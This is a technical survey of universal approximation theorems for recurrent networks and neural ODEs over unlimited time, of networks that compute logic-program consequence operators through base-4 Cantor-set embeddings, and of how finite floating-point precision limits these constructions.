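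At every moment the network makes a small error in the rate of change, and the effect of each error then fades. At any later time, the remaining effects add up to at most b times the largest error in the rate. If a deviation of size h shrinks to at most c·h·e^(−κt) after time t, then b = c/κ. Slower shrinking, to at most c·h/(1 + t)^(1+κ), also gives b = c/κ.

For targets with a finite Barron constant, Hanson's estimate of the number of units needed grows like 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error, and does not depend on how long the network runs. But in the finite-time proofs, the network's accuracy must increase exponentially with the length of the run.

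Other results for unlimited time rely on *fading memory*, which means that the present output depends very little on inputs from the distant past. If a system halves the effect of an old input at every step, twenty steps reduce it about a millionfold, so ignoring older inputs barely changes the output. Hanson shows that a feedforward network applied to a sliding window of fixed length can approximate such a system at all times, so the approximation does not require feedback.

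Stability of this kind makes the guarantee possible, but it excludes systems that have to remember something indefinitely. If all trajectories converge, the state eventually no longer depends on where it started. A switch that stays where someone left it is not incrementally stable. The consequence operator of the one-line program "p if p" isn't either, because it leaves the truth value of p unchanged.

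### Systems with several attractors

An attractor is a state, or set of states, that nearby trajectories approach, and its basin is the set of starting points whose trajectories approach it. The switch has two attractors. Ságodi and Park (2026), in *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees*, prove the first approximation theorems for systems with several attractors over unlimited time. They remark that almost any architecture, even a linear one, suffices for finite times, but that such models can behave very differently when run beyond the period they were built for. They identify three ways in which a network with a tiny error in its rate of change can still end up far from its target.

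Ságodi and Park's main example is the double-well system x′ = x − x³ on the interval from −2 to 2. It has attractors at −1 and 1, whose basins are separated by an unstable fixed point at 0. In one illustration, they subtract 0.15·cos(2x) from the rate of change, which moves the boundary between the basins from 0 to about 0.147. A trajectory that starts at 0.1 should go to 1 but now ends near −1, so its error grows to nearly 2. If the attractors stood for true and false, the trajectory would end at the wrong truth value. About 3.7% of the interval consists of starting points that now lead to the wrong attractor.

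With 0.01 in place of 0.15, the share falls to about 0.25%, and a better network would reduce it further. But it is unlikely to reach zero, because the boundary of an approximate system will almost never fall in exactly the right place. Points just outside the affected strip also lead to errors. From 0.011, for example, the perturbed system reaches the correct well more than two time units late and is far from the true trajectory in the meantime.

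Ságodi and Park therefore weaken the definition of success. A network is ε-δ close to its target if the starting points from which the error *ever* exceeds ε make up less than a fraction δ of the domain. They prove that such a network exists for every ε and δ if the target meets four conditions. Every trajectory of the target must end at one of finitely many fixed points, and states near each fixed point must move towards or away from it exponentially fast. The arrangement of basins must survive small changes to F, and the state must be unable to leave the domain.

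The proof requires the network to approximate the slopes of F as well as its values, because a network with accurate values but inaccurate slopes could have extra fixed points. If both are accurate, the network has the same arrangement of attractors as the target. Near the boundaries between basins, the network may send some starting points to the wrong attractor, but the boundaries have zero volume, so the volume of these regions goes to zero as the approximation improves. For all other starting points, contraction near the attractors keeps the error bounded for all time.

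When a system settles into a repeating cycle instead of a fixed point, a network approximating it can drift out of phase. Suppose the true cycle takes 1 second and the network's takes 1.001 seconds. Even if the two cycles have almost exactly the same shape, the network is half a cycle behind after 500 seconds. Making the periods closer only delays this.

Ságodi and Park remove the drift by matching the period exactly. If the system has one cycle, they multiply the network's whole rate of change by the ratio of its period to the true period. If it has several, they apply a separate correction in a small region around each. This proves that a suitable network exists, but almost any change to its weights would bring back the drift. Ságodi and Park think ordinary gradient-based training is unlikely ever to provide the guarantee for systems with cycles.

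Some systems have a continuous attractor, a line or ring of neutral fixed points that could store a continuous quantity such as the direction of an animal's head. The rate of change is exactly zero at these points, so almost any small error in it makes the state drift, typically towards a few isolated points, and the stored value is gradually lost.

In this case Ságodi and Park replace the continuum with a row of separate attractors less than ε/2 apart. The state slides to a nearby attractor and stays there, so the network in effect rounds the stored value. The method also works for a continuous family of cycles, but only if they all have the same period.

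ε-δ closeness bounds the mean squared error, the usual measure in training. If the domain has diameter D, the mean squared error, averaged over starting points and over all time, is at most ε² + δD². For the double well, D = 4, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the bound is 0.17, of which 0.16 comes from the misdirected starting points. A low mean squared error does not imply ε-δ closeness, because the network may still have the wrong attractors.

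The theorems concern neural ODEs, not recurrent networks in the usual sense. In a neural ODE, a feedforward network computes the rate of change directly, so the state has the same variables as the target. A recurrent network generally needs extra hidden units, as in Funahashi and Nakamura's proof. Hanson gives a conversion from neural ODEs to recurrent networks with no loss of accuracy, in which one additional unit stays constant and supplies the term that Funahashi and Nakamura leave out. With this conversion, the fixed-point theorem seems to extend to continuous-time recurrent networks, as long as the hidden units start at exactly the matching values. Ságodi and Park do not take this step, and their theorems do not cover chaotic systems or systems with inputs.

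### One fixed network that improves as it runs

In all these theorems, a smaller tolerance requires a new network. Abadie and colleagues avoid this for any continuous function f on the interval from −1 to 1 by running a fixed recurrent network for longer. The network receives x at the first step and nothing afterwards, and its output after t steps is its estimate of f(x). As t grows, the largest error over the interval tends to zero.

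The network has at most 5,320 hidden units, and only its weights depend on f. No weight exceeds 5(1 + M) in absolute value, where M is the largest absolute value of f. An earlier result from the same group covered polynomials, but the number of units grew with the degree. That result did not extend to all continuous functions, because approximating them ever more closely with polynomials would have required an infinitely large network.

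Here the network uses its time steps to carry out a calculation, and each round improves the estimate. It does not have to match the state of a process at each step t.

By Weierstrass's theorem, some sequence of polynomials converges uniformly to f. Abadie and colleagues truncate the coefficients to finitely many binary digits and write the whole sequence on the tape of an imaginary machine. Like a Turing machine, it moves along the tape and acts on the symbols there, but it also has a few registers that hold real numbers, one of which contains x. The machine evaluates each polynomial in turn at x and outputs the result, continuing forever. The same machine works for all functions because only the tape depends on f.

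The tape cannot also hold x, because the output of a ReLU network after any fixed number of steps depends continuously on its input, while the binary digits of x jump as x varies. The machine therefore only adds, scales and approximately multiplies the contents of its registers, in an order that the tape determines, and never inspects x.

The last step is to turn the machine into a network. Each half of the tape becomes a single number in base 4, with digits −1, 0 and 1. The first symbol determines which of three separate intervals the number lies in, so a few ReLU units can read the symbol without error. Subtracting that symbol's term and multiplying by 4 moves the next symbol into first place. The network takes four steps to carry out one step of the machine. Its size does not depend on f because the digits of one of its constants contain the infinite list of polynomials, and all of those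 digits must be exact.

For a polynomial a₀ + a₁x + … + a_N x^N the error after t steps is at most

2 · 2^(−t/(72(N+1)))

once t is large enough. For x² the bound holds from step 5,400, when it is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and it halves every 216 steps after that. To achieve this rate the machine doubles the number of binary digits from one round to the next, so that all the earlier rounds together cost about as much as the latest one. If it added only one digit per round, the error would shrink like 2^(−√t), which is much slower.

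A fixed network cannot avoid long runs. After t steps, the output of a ReLU network with m hidden units is a piecewise-linear function of x with at most (m + 1)^(t+1) pieces. A straight line over an interval of length ℓ misses x² by at least ℓ²/8 somewhere, so approximating x² within ε on the interval from −1 to 1 takes at least 1/√(2ε) pieces. Therefore

ε ≥ ½ (m + 1)^(−2(t+1))

The error can shrink exponentially with running time but no faster, and no fixed network reaches every accuracy by a fixed step. However, there is a wide gap between what this inequality permits and what the construction guarantees. With 5,320 units, the inequality does not rule out an error of 10⁻¹² after the first update following the input step, while the construction guarantees that error only after about 8,800 steps.

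Less smooth functions take more steps to approximate. For functions whose Lipschitz constant and absolute value are at most 1, Abadie and colleagues achieve an error of order (log t)²/t after t steps with at most 6,700 units. They also show that the worst-case error for this class cannot fall faster than 1/t when the number of units and the size of the weights have fixed limits. This is because networks within those limits can produce only a limited number of distinguishable functions in t steps, too few to approximate every function in the class more closely.

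## Recurrent networks that approximate the semantics of a logic program

In 1994, Hölldobler and Kalinke showed how to build a recurrent network that exactly computes the consequence operator of a logic program with finitely many ground atoms, so these programs need no approximation theorem. In 1999, they and Störr studied programs with infinitely many ground atoms, for which they had to approximate the operator.

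### One hidden unit for each rule

Hitzler and colleagues present the 1994 construction with threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Every atom has one input unit and one output unit, and every rule has one hidden unit. The input units for the atoms in a rule's body connect to the rule's hidden unit, with weight 1 for an unnegated atom and −1 for a negated one. The hidden unit's threshold is l − 0.5, where l is the number of unnegated atoms in the body. The hidden unit connects with weight 1 to the output unit for the rule's head, and that output unit has threshold 0.5.

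If the body is true, its l unnegated atoms contribute 1 each and its negated atoms contribute nothing, so the sum is l and the hidden unit turns on. If the body is false, an unnegated atom is false and contributes nothing, or a negated atom is true and subtracts 1, so the sum is at most l − 1 and the unit stays off. The output unit turns on if at least one rule for its atom has a true body, as the definition of T_P requires. A fact has an empty body, so its hidden unit has no inputs. Its threshold is −0.5, so it is always on.

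Hitzler and colleagues give this example:

```
a.
c if a and not b.
c if not a and b.
```

The three hidden units have thresholds −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. If all three atoms start false, the first pass through the network turns on only a. The second pass also turns on c, because a is now true and b is false. Nothing changes after that. If all three atoms start true, the network reaches the same state, also in two passes.

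The hidden layer is necessary even for programs without negation. For example, a network without hidden units can't compute the two rules "a if c and d" and "a if e and f". Its output unit for a would turn on when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold θ. The unit has to turn on when only c and d are true, and also when only e and f are true, so the four weights must add up to at least 2θ. But it has to stay off when only c and e are true, and when only d and f are true, so the same weights must also add up to less than 2θ, which is impossible.

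Feeding the network's outputs back into its inputs makes it apply T_P repeatedly. If the program is acyclic, the network reaches the unique supported model from any starting state. Hitzler and colleagues also mention a converse, that if the network ends in the same state from every starting state, T_P is a contraction under some measure of distance between interpretations. The program "p if not p" has no supported model, and its network switches p on and off forever.

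A single application of T_P takes two time steps, however large the program is. The number of applications needed depends on the length of the rule chains. If a₁ is a fact and each later atom aᵢ₊₁ follows from aᵢ, the network turns on one more atom in each pass and is no faster than an ordinary sequential computer. Hitzler and colleagues find this unsurprising, because computer scientists do not expect parallel machines to dramatically speed up inference from negation-free rules.

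Each unit in this network represents one atom or one rule, so an observer can recover the program from the weights. Programs with infinitely many atoms require a different representation.

### Turning an interpretation into a number

The 1999 theorem covers acyclic programs with an *injective* level mapping, one that gives no two atoms the same level. The even/odd program has such a mapping, with e(n) at level 2n + 1 and o(n) at level 2n + 2. The embedding adds up one term for each true atom:

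ι(I) = Σ b^(−|A|), over all atoms A that are true in I

where |A| is the level of A and b is a whole number. Written in base b, the code ι(I) has a 1 in place k after the point if the atom at level k is true, and a 0 if it is false. In base 4, the interpretation in which only e(0) is true has the code 0.1, which is 1/4. If everything is false the code is 0, and if everything is true it is 0.1111…, which is 1/3.

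Base 2 does not give every interpretation a unique code, because 0.0111… equals 0.1 in base 2, just as 0.999… equals 1 in decimal notation. The interpretation in which only e(0) is true would therefore have the same code as the one in which every atom except e(0) is true.

In larger bases all codes are distinct, and one can work out how far apart they must be. Suppose that two interpretations first differ at level n. The atom at that level adds b^(−n) to one code and nothing to the other. The atoms at higher levels can make up at most

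b^(−(n+1)) + b^(−(n+2)) + … = b^(−n)/(b − 1)

of this difference, so the two codes are at least b^(−n)·(b − 2)/(b − 1) apart. In base 4 this is ⅔·4^(−n).

The codes therefore leave gaps on the number line. In base 4 they all lie between 0 and 1/3. If e(0) is false, the code is at most 0.0111…, or 1/12, and if e(0) is true, it is at least 1/4, so none lie between 1/12 and 1/4. The truth value of o(0) splits each of the two remaining pieces in the same way, that of e(1) splits the resulting four, and so on. The points that remain after infinitely many splits form a version of the Cantor set, which is closed and bounded, and hence compact, as Funahashi's theorem requires.

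This embedding is one of many. In *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler use base 3 with the digits 0 and 2, and point out that uncountably many other mappings between interpretations and points of the Cantor set are continuous in both directions. An observer therefore cannot decode the network's output without knowing which embedding its designer chose.

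### Why the embedded operator is a contraction

The embedding turns T_P into a function on numbers, f(x) = ι(T_P(ι⁻¹(x))). To compute f(x), one decodes x, applies T_P and encodes the result.

Let two interpretations again differ first at level n. The program is acyclic, so the new value of an atom at level n or below depends only on atoms below level n, where the two interpretations agree. After one application of T_P they therefore agree up to and including level n. Their codes can now differ by at most b^(−n)/(b − 1), the total contribution of all the higher levels. Before the application, the codes were at least b^(−n)·(b − 2)/(b − 1) apart. Dividing one bound by the other shows that f multiplies distances by at most

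1/(b − 2)

Bader and Hitzler state the same constant in *Logic Programs, Iterated Function Systems, and Recurrent Radial Basis Function Networks*. It is 1 in base 3, which does not guarantee a contraction, but 1/2 in base 4, which does.

For the even/odd program, the actual factor is close to this bound. The interpretation in which only e(0) is true has code 1/4, and the one in which everything except e(0) is true has code 1/12, so they are 1/6 apart. After one application of T_P, the codes are 61/240 and 79/240, which are 3/40 apart. The new distance is 0.45 times the old one, which is the largest factor for this program.

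### From one application to the supported model

A contraction is continuous, so Funahashi's theorem gives a network that is uniformly close to f on the Cantor set. Feedback requires more, because the network's output becomes its next input and will usually miss the Cantor set slightly. The proof therefore extends f to a function F on the whole number line by drawing a straight line across each gap. Here F can be kept constant to the left of 0 and to the right of 1/3. Each line joins two values of f, which is a contraction with factor 1/2, so its slope is at most 1/2 in absolute value. F is therefore also a contraction with factor 1/2, and its values lie between 0 and 1/3.

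Suppose a network approximates F to within some small ε on the interval from −1 to 1. Its outputs then lie between −ε and 1/3 + ε, so its state never leaves the interval where the approximation holds.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a contraction on a complete space (one with no missing limit points, such as the number line) has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying the contraction from any starting point leads to it. Let x* be the fixed point of F. If the starting point is the code of an interpretation, every later point is also such a code, and so is the limit x*, because the Cantor set is closed. T_P therefore leaves the interpretation coded by x* unchanged, so this interpretation is the program's supported model.

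For a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, the error formula for recurrent networks gives a bound of 2ε at every step. The true sequence converges to x*, so the network's state eventually stays within any given distance greater than 2ε of x*. We can make this distance as small as we like by choosing ε small enough, which proves the theorem.

The network's slopes may be inaccurate, so the network itself may not be a contraction, and its state could keep moving within a tiny interval around x* instead of settling on a single value.

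### The even/odd program in numbers

In the supported model, e(0) is true, o(0) and e(1) are false, and o(1) is true. This pattern repeats for each later pair of numbers, so the model's code in base 4 is 0.100110011001…. The first block of four digits is worth 1/4 + 1/256 = 65/256, and all the blocks add up to 65/255, or 13/51.

Bader and colleagues define the distance between two interpretations as 2^(−n), where n is the lowest level at which they differ. Starting from the interpretation in which everything is false, T_P approaches the model as follows:

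| Applications of T_P | Code in base 4 | Value of the code | Distance from the model | Difference from 13/51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000… | 0 | 2⁻¹ | 0.2549 |
| 1 | 0.110101… | 19/60 ≈ 0.3167 | 2⁻² | 0.0618 |
| 2 | 0.101111… | 13/48 ≈ 0.2708 | 2⁻³ | 0.0159 |
| 3 | 0.100010… | 241/960 ≈ 0.2510 | 2⁻⁴ | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.100100… | 65/256 ≈ 0.2539 | 2⁻⁵ | 0.0010 |

Each application corrects one more digit, so the difference from 13/51 shrinks by a factor of about four, faster than the halving the proof guarantees.

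To recover truth values from the network's state, an observer can look for the nearest code and decode it. Interpretations that differ at level n or below have codes at least ⅔·4^(−n) apart, so the observer reads the first n atoms correctly if the state is less than ⅓·4^(−n) from the model's code. The network's own error contributes up to 2ε, so correct reading in the long run requires

ε < 4^(−n)/6

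For the first six atoms, which cover the numbers 0, 1 and 2, ε must be below about 0.00004. With ε = 0.00001, seven steps are enough. After seven steps, the first seven digits of the true sequence are correct, so it is within 4⁻⁷/3 (about 0.00002) of 13/51. Adding the network's error of at most 0.00002 gives a total of at most about 0.00004, which is below the limit of 0.00008.

Each additional atom makes the requirement on ε four times as strict, so the numerical precision of an actual machine limits how many atoms it can represent this way.

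### Which programs have a continuous operator

Hitzler and colleagues show that the approach can handle far more programs than the acyclic ones with injective level mappings. They prove that an embedded consequence operator is continuous if and only if it is *locally finite*. This means that for every interpretation I and every atom A, finitely many of the truth values in I are enough to determine whether A is true after the operator is applied to I. This always holds when A comes out true, because one rule with a true body is enough and that body is finite. The condition can fail only when A comes out false, because then every rule for A must have a false body, and there may be infinitely many such rules.

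This happens in the program "p if q(X)", in a language with the constant 0 and the function s. The program makes p true exactly when at least one q(n) is true, no matter how large n is. If p has level 1 and q(n) has level n + 2, the interpretation in which only q(n) is true has the code 4^(−(n+2)). This code tends to 0 as n grows, but f always maps it to 1/4. Since f(0) = 0, the function jumps at 0, and no network with continuous units can approximate it uniformly with an error below 1/8.

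The same program shows why the 1999 theorem requires an injective level mapping. The program is acyclic, since one can put all the q(n) at level 1 and p at level 2. In an injective mapping, however, the q(n) occupy infinitely many levels, so p cannot be above all of them.

The variable X in this program is *local*, meaning it occurs in a rule's body but not in its head. If a program has no local variables, each atom is the head of only finitely many ground rules, so the operator is continuous. A program with local variables can also have a continuous operator. For example, adding the rule "p if not q(0)" to this program makes p true under every interpretation, and the operator is continuous again.

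If T_P is continuous, a network can uniformly approximate a single application of it, but repeated application is not guaranteed to converge to a unique supported model. The program "p if p", for example, has a continuous operator but two supported models.

Many logic programmers would accept only the model in which p is false, because in the other the only support for p is p itself. *Stable* models, which exclude such circular support, are the fixed points of another operator. Given an interpretation I, this operator discards the rules that contain a negated atom true in I, deletes the negated atoms from the other rules, and returns everything that follows from the facts and the remaining rules. Hitzler, in *Corollaries on the fixpoint completion*, uses Wendt's result that this operator is the ordinary consequence operator of a transformed program. Funahashi's theorem therefore applies whenever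 the operator is continuous.

Hitzler also concludes that the stable-model operator is continuous for every program without local variables, but this is not correct. A counterexample is

```
p(X) if p(s(X)).
p(X) if not q(X).
```

If every q(n) is true in I, p(0) cannot be derived. If q(n) is false for even one n, the second rule yields p(n), and the first rule then yields p(n−1), p(n−2) and so on down to p(0). The value of p(0) therefore depends on infinitely many atoms, which makes the operator discontinuous at I. Networks can still approximate stable-model semantics uniformly for many programs, but one has to check the operator's continuity separately.

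### Operators with jumps

Hitzler and colleagues prove that the consequence operator of every logic program is measurable. A theorem by Hornik and colleagues on measurable functions then implies that networks can approximate the operator, even if it is discontinuous, except on a set of small probability.

This guarantee is weak because the Cantor set has length zero. After k splits, the set lies within 2ᵏ intervals, each of length 4^(−k)/3, so their total length, 2^(−k)/3, tends to zero as k grows. If the probability distribution is uniform over an interval, a network can give the wrong output at the code of every interpretation without affecting the measured error.

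The theorem also allows other distributions, including ones concentrated on the Cantor set. For example, one could choose each atom's truth value by a fair coin toss and require the network to be accurate for nearly all of the resulting interpretations. But each interpretation then has probability zero, including the supported model and the interpretations T_P produces on the way to it. The network could meet the requirement and still be wrong on these, and since feedback can make a rare error permanent, it might not find the model.

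Hitzler and colleagues try to strengthen the result for interpretations in which only finitely many atoms are true or only finitely many are false. They show that for each such interpretation I and each ε, some network maps some input within ε of ι(I) to an output within ε of the code of T_P(I). The network may differ for each I, so one that ignores its input and always outputs that code meets the condition, and the result adds almost nothing. Hitzler and colleagues regard their results for discontinuous operators as unsatisfactory, and Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler later listed as an open question whether measurability is useful for joining logic and networks.

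### A gap in the proof for repeated application

Hitzler and colleagues also want to bound the error after n steps for every continuous operator. They extend f to a continuous function F on [0, 1] and state that F has a Lipschitz constant λ because it is continuous on a compact interval. They then derive the usual error bound from λ.

But a continuous function on a compact interval need not have a Lipschitz constant. The square root, for example, takes 0 to 0 and 0.000001 to 0.001, so it magnifies the distance between these inputs a thousandfold, and inputs closer to 0 give even larger factors.

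The gap affects actual programs as well. Bader and Hitzler report an example by Howard Blair, which in slightly different notation is

```
p(X) if p(g(X,X)).
```

where g builds a new term from two others. It has no local variables, so its consequence operator is continuous. Bader and Hitzler leave it to the reader to verify that no injective level mapping gives the operator a Lipschitz constant.

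One can prove this by counting. For any term t, changing the truth value of p(g(t,t)) changes only p(t) in the output. If p(g(t,t)) is at level m and p(t) at level k, the input code changes by 4^(−m) and the output code by 4^(−k), so f magnifies the difference by a factor of 4^(m−k). A Lipschitz constant for f would therefore require m − k to be bounded above over all t.

Repeatedly replacing a term t with g(t,t) produces a chain of terms. The levels of the corresponding atoms eventually exceed every bound but rise by at most c at each step, so above its starting level the chain has an atom in every block of c consecutive levels. Infinitely many terms do not have the form g(t,t), and each of them starts a separate chain. Above the starting levels of any c + 1 of these chains, every block of c consecutive levels must contain an atom from each chain, which is impossible if the atoms all have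 different levels.

The error bound does hold if one *assumes* a Lipschitz constant λ. The program "p(X) if p(s(X))" has one. With p(k) at level k + 1, the program's operator deletes the first digit of the code and moves the others one place forward, so λ = 4. The bound after n steps is then ε(4ⁿ − 1)/3. If ε is one millionth, the bound after ten steps exceeds 1/3, the width of the whole range of codes.

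Without a Lipschitz constant, one can still approximate any fixed number of steps, because F is uniformly continuous. Suppose that the error after N steps must be at most η. Uniform continuity supplies a distance η′ such that F takes any two points within η′ of each other to points within η/2 of each other. It is therefore enough for the error after N − 1 steps to be at most η′ and for the network's own error in the last step to be at most η/2. Repeating the argument backwards to the first step gives N requirements on ε, and some positive ε meets them all. (One can extend F beyond the interval as a constant, so that small errors do not carry the state outside the domain.)

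This argument also re-establishes a corollary that Hitzler and colleagues derive from their bound. If repeated application of T_P from some interpretation converges to a supported model, then for any tolerance there is a network whose state is within that tolerance of the model's code after a certain number of steps. The corollary does not cover later steps, in which the state may drift away again. The 1999 theorem does not have this weakness, because its factor of 1/2 comes from the level mapping rather than from continuity.

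### Building the network

Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler acknowledge that the more general theorem for continuous operators, like the 1999 theorem, "provides no means of actually obtaining an approximating network". The embedding also assumes that a unit can hold a real number with unlimited precision.

Bader and Hitzler looked for a construction after plotting the graph of f for several programs and noticing that all the plots resembled fractals. The likely reason is easy to see in the program

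```
n(0).
n(s(X)) if n(X).
```

Its operator puts a 1 in front of all the digits, so f(x) = x/4 + 1/4. The part of the graph over codes that begin with a given digit is a quarter-size copy of the whole graph. Bader and Hitzler use this kind of self-similarity to build a recurrent network that zooms in on the right part of the graph in stages. Their method works for any program whose f has a Lipschitz constant, but achieving a given accuracy requires knowing that constant, and they know of no general way to find it. The network uses 2ᴾ hidden units for an error of order 4^(−P), so its size grows exponentially with the number of correct digits.

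Bader and colleagues use a more direct method for acyclic programs with injective level mappings. They choose a level n and keep only the ground rules whose heads have level n or below. For the even/odd program and n = 3, three rules remain: e(0) is a fact, o(0) holds if e(0) does not, and e(1) holds if o(0) does. The outcome depends only on e(0) and o(0), so the shortened program's f is constant on each of four pieces of the Cantor set:

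| e(0) | o(0) | Codes from … to … | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | 0 to 1/48 | 20/64 |
| F | T | 1/16 to 1/12 | 21/64 |
| T | F | 1/4 to 13/48 | 16/64 |
| T | T | 5/16 to 1/3 | 17/64 |

Three steps, one in each gap, reproduce this function. They can be at the midpoints of the gaps, 1/24, 1/6 and 7/24, with heights 1/64, −5/64 and 1/64 added to a constant 20/64. Steep sigmoids can replace the steps because the network only needs to be accurate on and near the Cantor set. With feedback, the state goes from 0 to 20/64, then to 17/64, then to 16/64, where it stays. This final value, 1/4, encodes that only e(0) is true, so all three atoms are correct.

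The hidden units of this network do not correspond to rules. The steps at 1/24 and 7/24 both add 1/64, the contribution of e(1), when o(0) is true. They express the same rule, once for when e(0) is false and once for when it is true. The step at 1/6 combines the effect of e(0) on o(0) with a correction to e(1). In a longer version of the program, the network has to repeat the rule for a high-level atom for every combination of truth values of the atoms below the one it depends on.

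For the first n atoms, this method distinguishes up to 2^(n−1) pieces and so needs up to 2^(n−1) − 1 steps. Six atoms need up to 31 steps, and twenty need up to 524,287.

For practical use, Bader and colleagues propose a version that encodes each interpretation as several numbers, for example one for the e atoms and one for the o atoms, so that each number needs less precision. The network has one hidden unit for every combination of truth values of the atoms up to the chosen level. The unit's incoming weights mark the centre of the region that contains the codes with that combination, and its outgoing weights are the code of the operator's output. When an input arrives, the unit for its region outputs 1 and all the others output 0, so the network returns the stored output. The network is therefore a lookup table whose size is exponential in the number of atoms.

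The even/odd program itself does not require so many units. Let u be the base-4 code of the e atoms alone and v that of the o atoms, so that e(n) and o(n) both occupy place n + 1. The rule that e(n+1) holds if o(n) does moves the digits of v one place back, and the fact e(0) puts a 1 in front. The rule that o(n) holds if e(n) does not turns every 0 in u into a 1 and every 1 into a 0. One application of T_P is therefore exactly

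u′ = v/4 + 1/4

v′ = 1/3 − u

Two linear units with feedback compute this for all of the infinitely many atoms at once. Two applications reduce every distance to a quarter of its original size, so the state converges to u = 4/15 and v = 1/15, the codes that Bader and colleagues give for the supported model. This works because each rule only copies or negates one atom and treats all numbers alike. A rule with two atoms in its body would generally need nonlinear units. Still, the example shows that the exponential size can come from the construction method rather than the program.

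In *Computing First-Order Logic Programs*, Bader, Garcez and Hitzler (2005) give a construction that follows the program's rules more closely. One network counts through the levels n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each rule, another network combines with this counter and determines whether the rule derives the atom at level n from the given interpretation. As in the 1994 construction, each rule has its own part of the network, but that part is now a whole subnetwork.

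All of these constructions start from a known program. The builder must fill in the lookup table by applying the shortened T_P to every combination of truth values before the network can run, so the builder has already computed every single-step answer the network gives. If the rules are unknown, the outgoing weights have to come from observed pairs of an interpretation and its successor, but the table still has an entry for every combination, including any that were never observed.

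## What finite numerical precision does to the theorems

The constructions so far put a whole interpretation, or even an infinite list of polynomials, into the digits of one number, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and 53 significant binary digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to the nearest such number.

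The theorems assume exact real numbers because their proofs rely on limits. In the proof by Leshno and colleagues, for example, the expression [φ((w + h)x − θ) − φ(wx − θ)]/h approaches the function they need as h shrinks. With w = 1 and h = 10⁻¹⁷, a computer rounds w + h to 1, so the two hidden units are identical and their difference is 0.

Rounding also makes addition non-associative. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, give an example with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have 24 significant bits. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴, so (1 + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ is 0, whereas 1 + (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) is 1. The result of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions, and some hardware changes that order from one run to the next.

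### How many atoms fit into one number

In the base-4 embedding, each atom takes one digit, or two bits. If e(0) is true, the code lies between 1/4 and 1/3, so its first significant bit is worth 2⁻² and its 53rd is worth 2⁻⁵⁴, or 4⁻²⁷. A 64-bit floating-point number can therefore hold the atoms at levels 1 to 27. For the even/odd program, these are both atoms for each number from 0 to 12, plus e(13). The atoms from level 28 up together add at most a third of a unit in the last place, so rounding removes them and leaves the first 27 digits intact. A 32-bit number holds about 12 atoms.

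The floating-point exponent does not help much. It lets a 64-bit number store 4⁻⁵⁰⁰ exactly, which is the code when the only true atom is at level 500. But e(0) is a fact, so it is true after one application of T_P, and from then on the last bit of the code represents 2⁻⁵⁴.

Half of the bits are always zero, because the base-4 digits are only 0 or 1. Base 3 would fit about 33 atoms, but it does not guarantee a contraction.

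In practice an observer can rely on fewer than 27 atoms. A network adds up many rounded terms, so its error at each step might be ten units in the last place. Reading n atoms correctly requires an error below 4⁻ⁿ/6, so an error of ten units would limit the observer to 24 atoms. Network size is as much of an obstacle, because the step-function construction needs up to 67 million steps for 27 atoms.

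Within these limits, the 1999 theorem still holds with rounding, except that the tolerance can no longer be arbitrarily small. If rounding adds at most r to the network's error ε at each step, the contraction keeps the total error below 2(ε + r), so the proof works for any tolerance comfortably above 2r.

If the operator is not a contraction, rounding can make the result completely wrong. For the program "p(X) if p(s(X))", the operator deletes the first digit of the code and moves the others forward. If every atom is true, the code is 1/3, which in base 4 is an endless string of ones, so the operator should leave it unchanged. But 64-bit floating point keeps only the first 27 ones. Each application removes one, and after 27 applications every atom is false. This is also a supported model of the program, so the mistake can't be detected from the final state alone.

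### More numbers, and the limit of any fixed memory

Bader and colleagues' version uses separate numbers for the e atoms and the o atoms, which doubles the capacity to 54 atoms, enough to cover the numbers from 0 to 26.

The two-unit linear network for the even/odd program, u′ = v/4 + 1/4 and v′ = 1/3 − u, works surprisingly well at this precision. The computer's value for 1/3 is exactly the code for 27 true atoms, so the subtraction has no rounding error. The other update pushes one digit out of range, and rounding drops it cleanly. After 54 updates from zero, the network has the correct values for all 54 atoms and stops changing. With exact numbers, it would approach the fixed point without ever reaching it.

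In general, m numbers hold about 27m atoms, so a thousand atoms need 38 numbers. Bader and colleagues conclude that their method can approximate an operator arbitrarily well even on a real computer. This is true in that a network exists for every tolerance, but a stricter tolerance eventually requires more inputs and outputs. At the extreme, each atom has its own number, as in the 1994 construction.

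A memory of B bits has 2ᴮ states, so it can record the truth values of at most B independent atoms, whatever the encoding. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent component of some recent language models. The model reads n bits, then a position j, and must output the bit at position j, flipped if the n bits contain an odd number of ones. At constant precision, a purely recurrent model needs at least n − 1 bits of state to do this.

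This follows from counting the possible lists of answers. The model receives j only after reading the bits, so its state must already determine the answer for every j. There are 2ⁿ possible lists if n is even, because the n answers determine the original string, and 2ⁿ⁻¹ if n is odd, because flipping every bit of a string leaves the answers the same. Writing intermediate notes after the question cannot recover lost bits. Adding attention layers helps because they can read the stored input, but that store grows with the length of the input.

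### Universal approximation with rounded numbers

Universal approximation does not depend on exact arithmetic. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) adds the target value's rounding error to the tolerance in the definition, since no output can be closer to the target value than the nearest floating-point number.

*Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) shows that, for suitable activation functions, networks that round after every operation can compute the rounded version of any real function on inputs between −1 and 1. With ReLU, this holds even for 8-bit numbers. Earlier proofs that assume exact arithmetic do not carry over, because rounding breaks formulas they rely on. For example, x − ReLU(x − y) equals the smaller of x and y in exact arithmetic, but if x = 1 and y is tiny, x − y rounds to 1 and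 the computer returns 0 instead of y.

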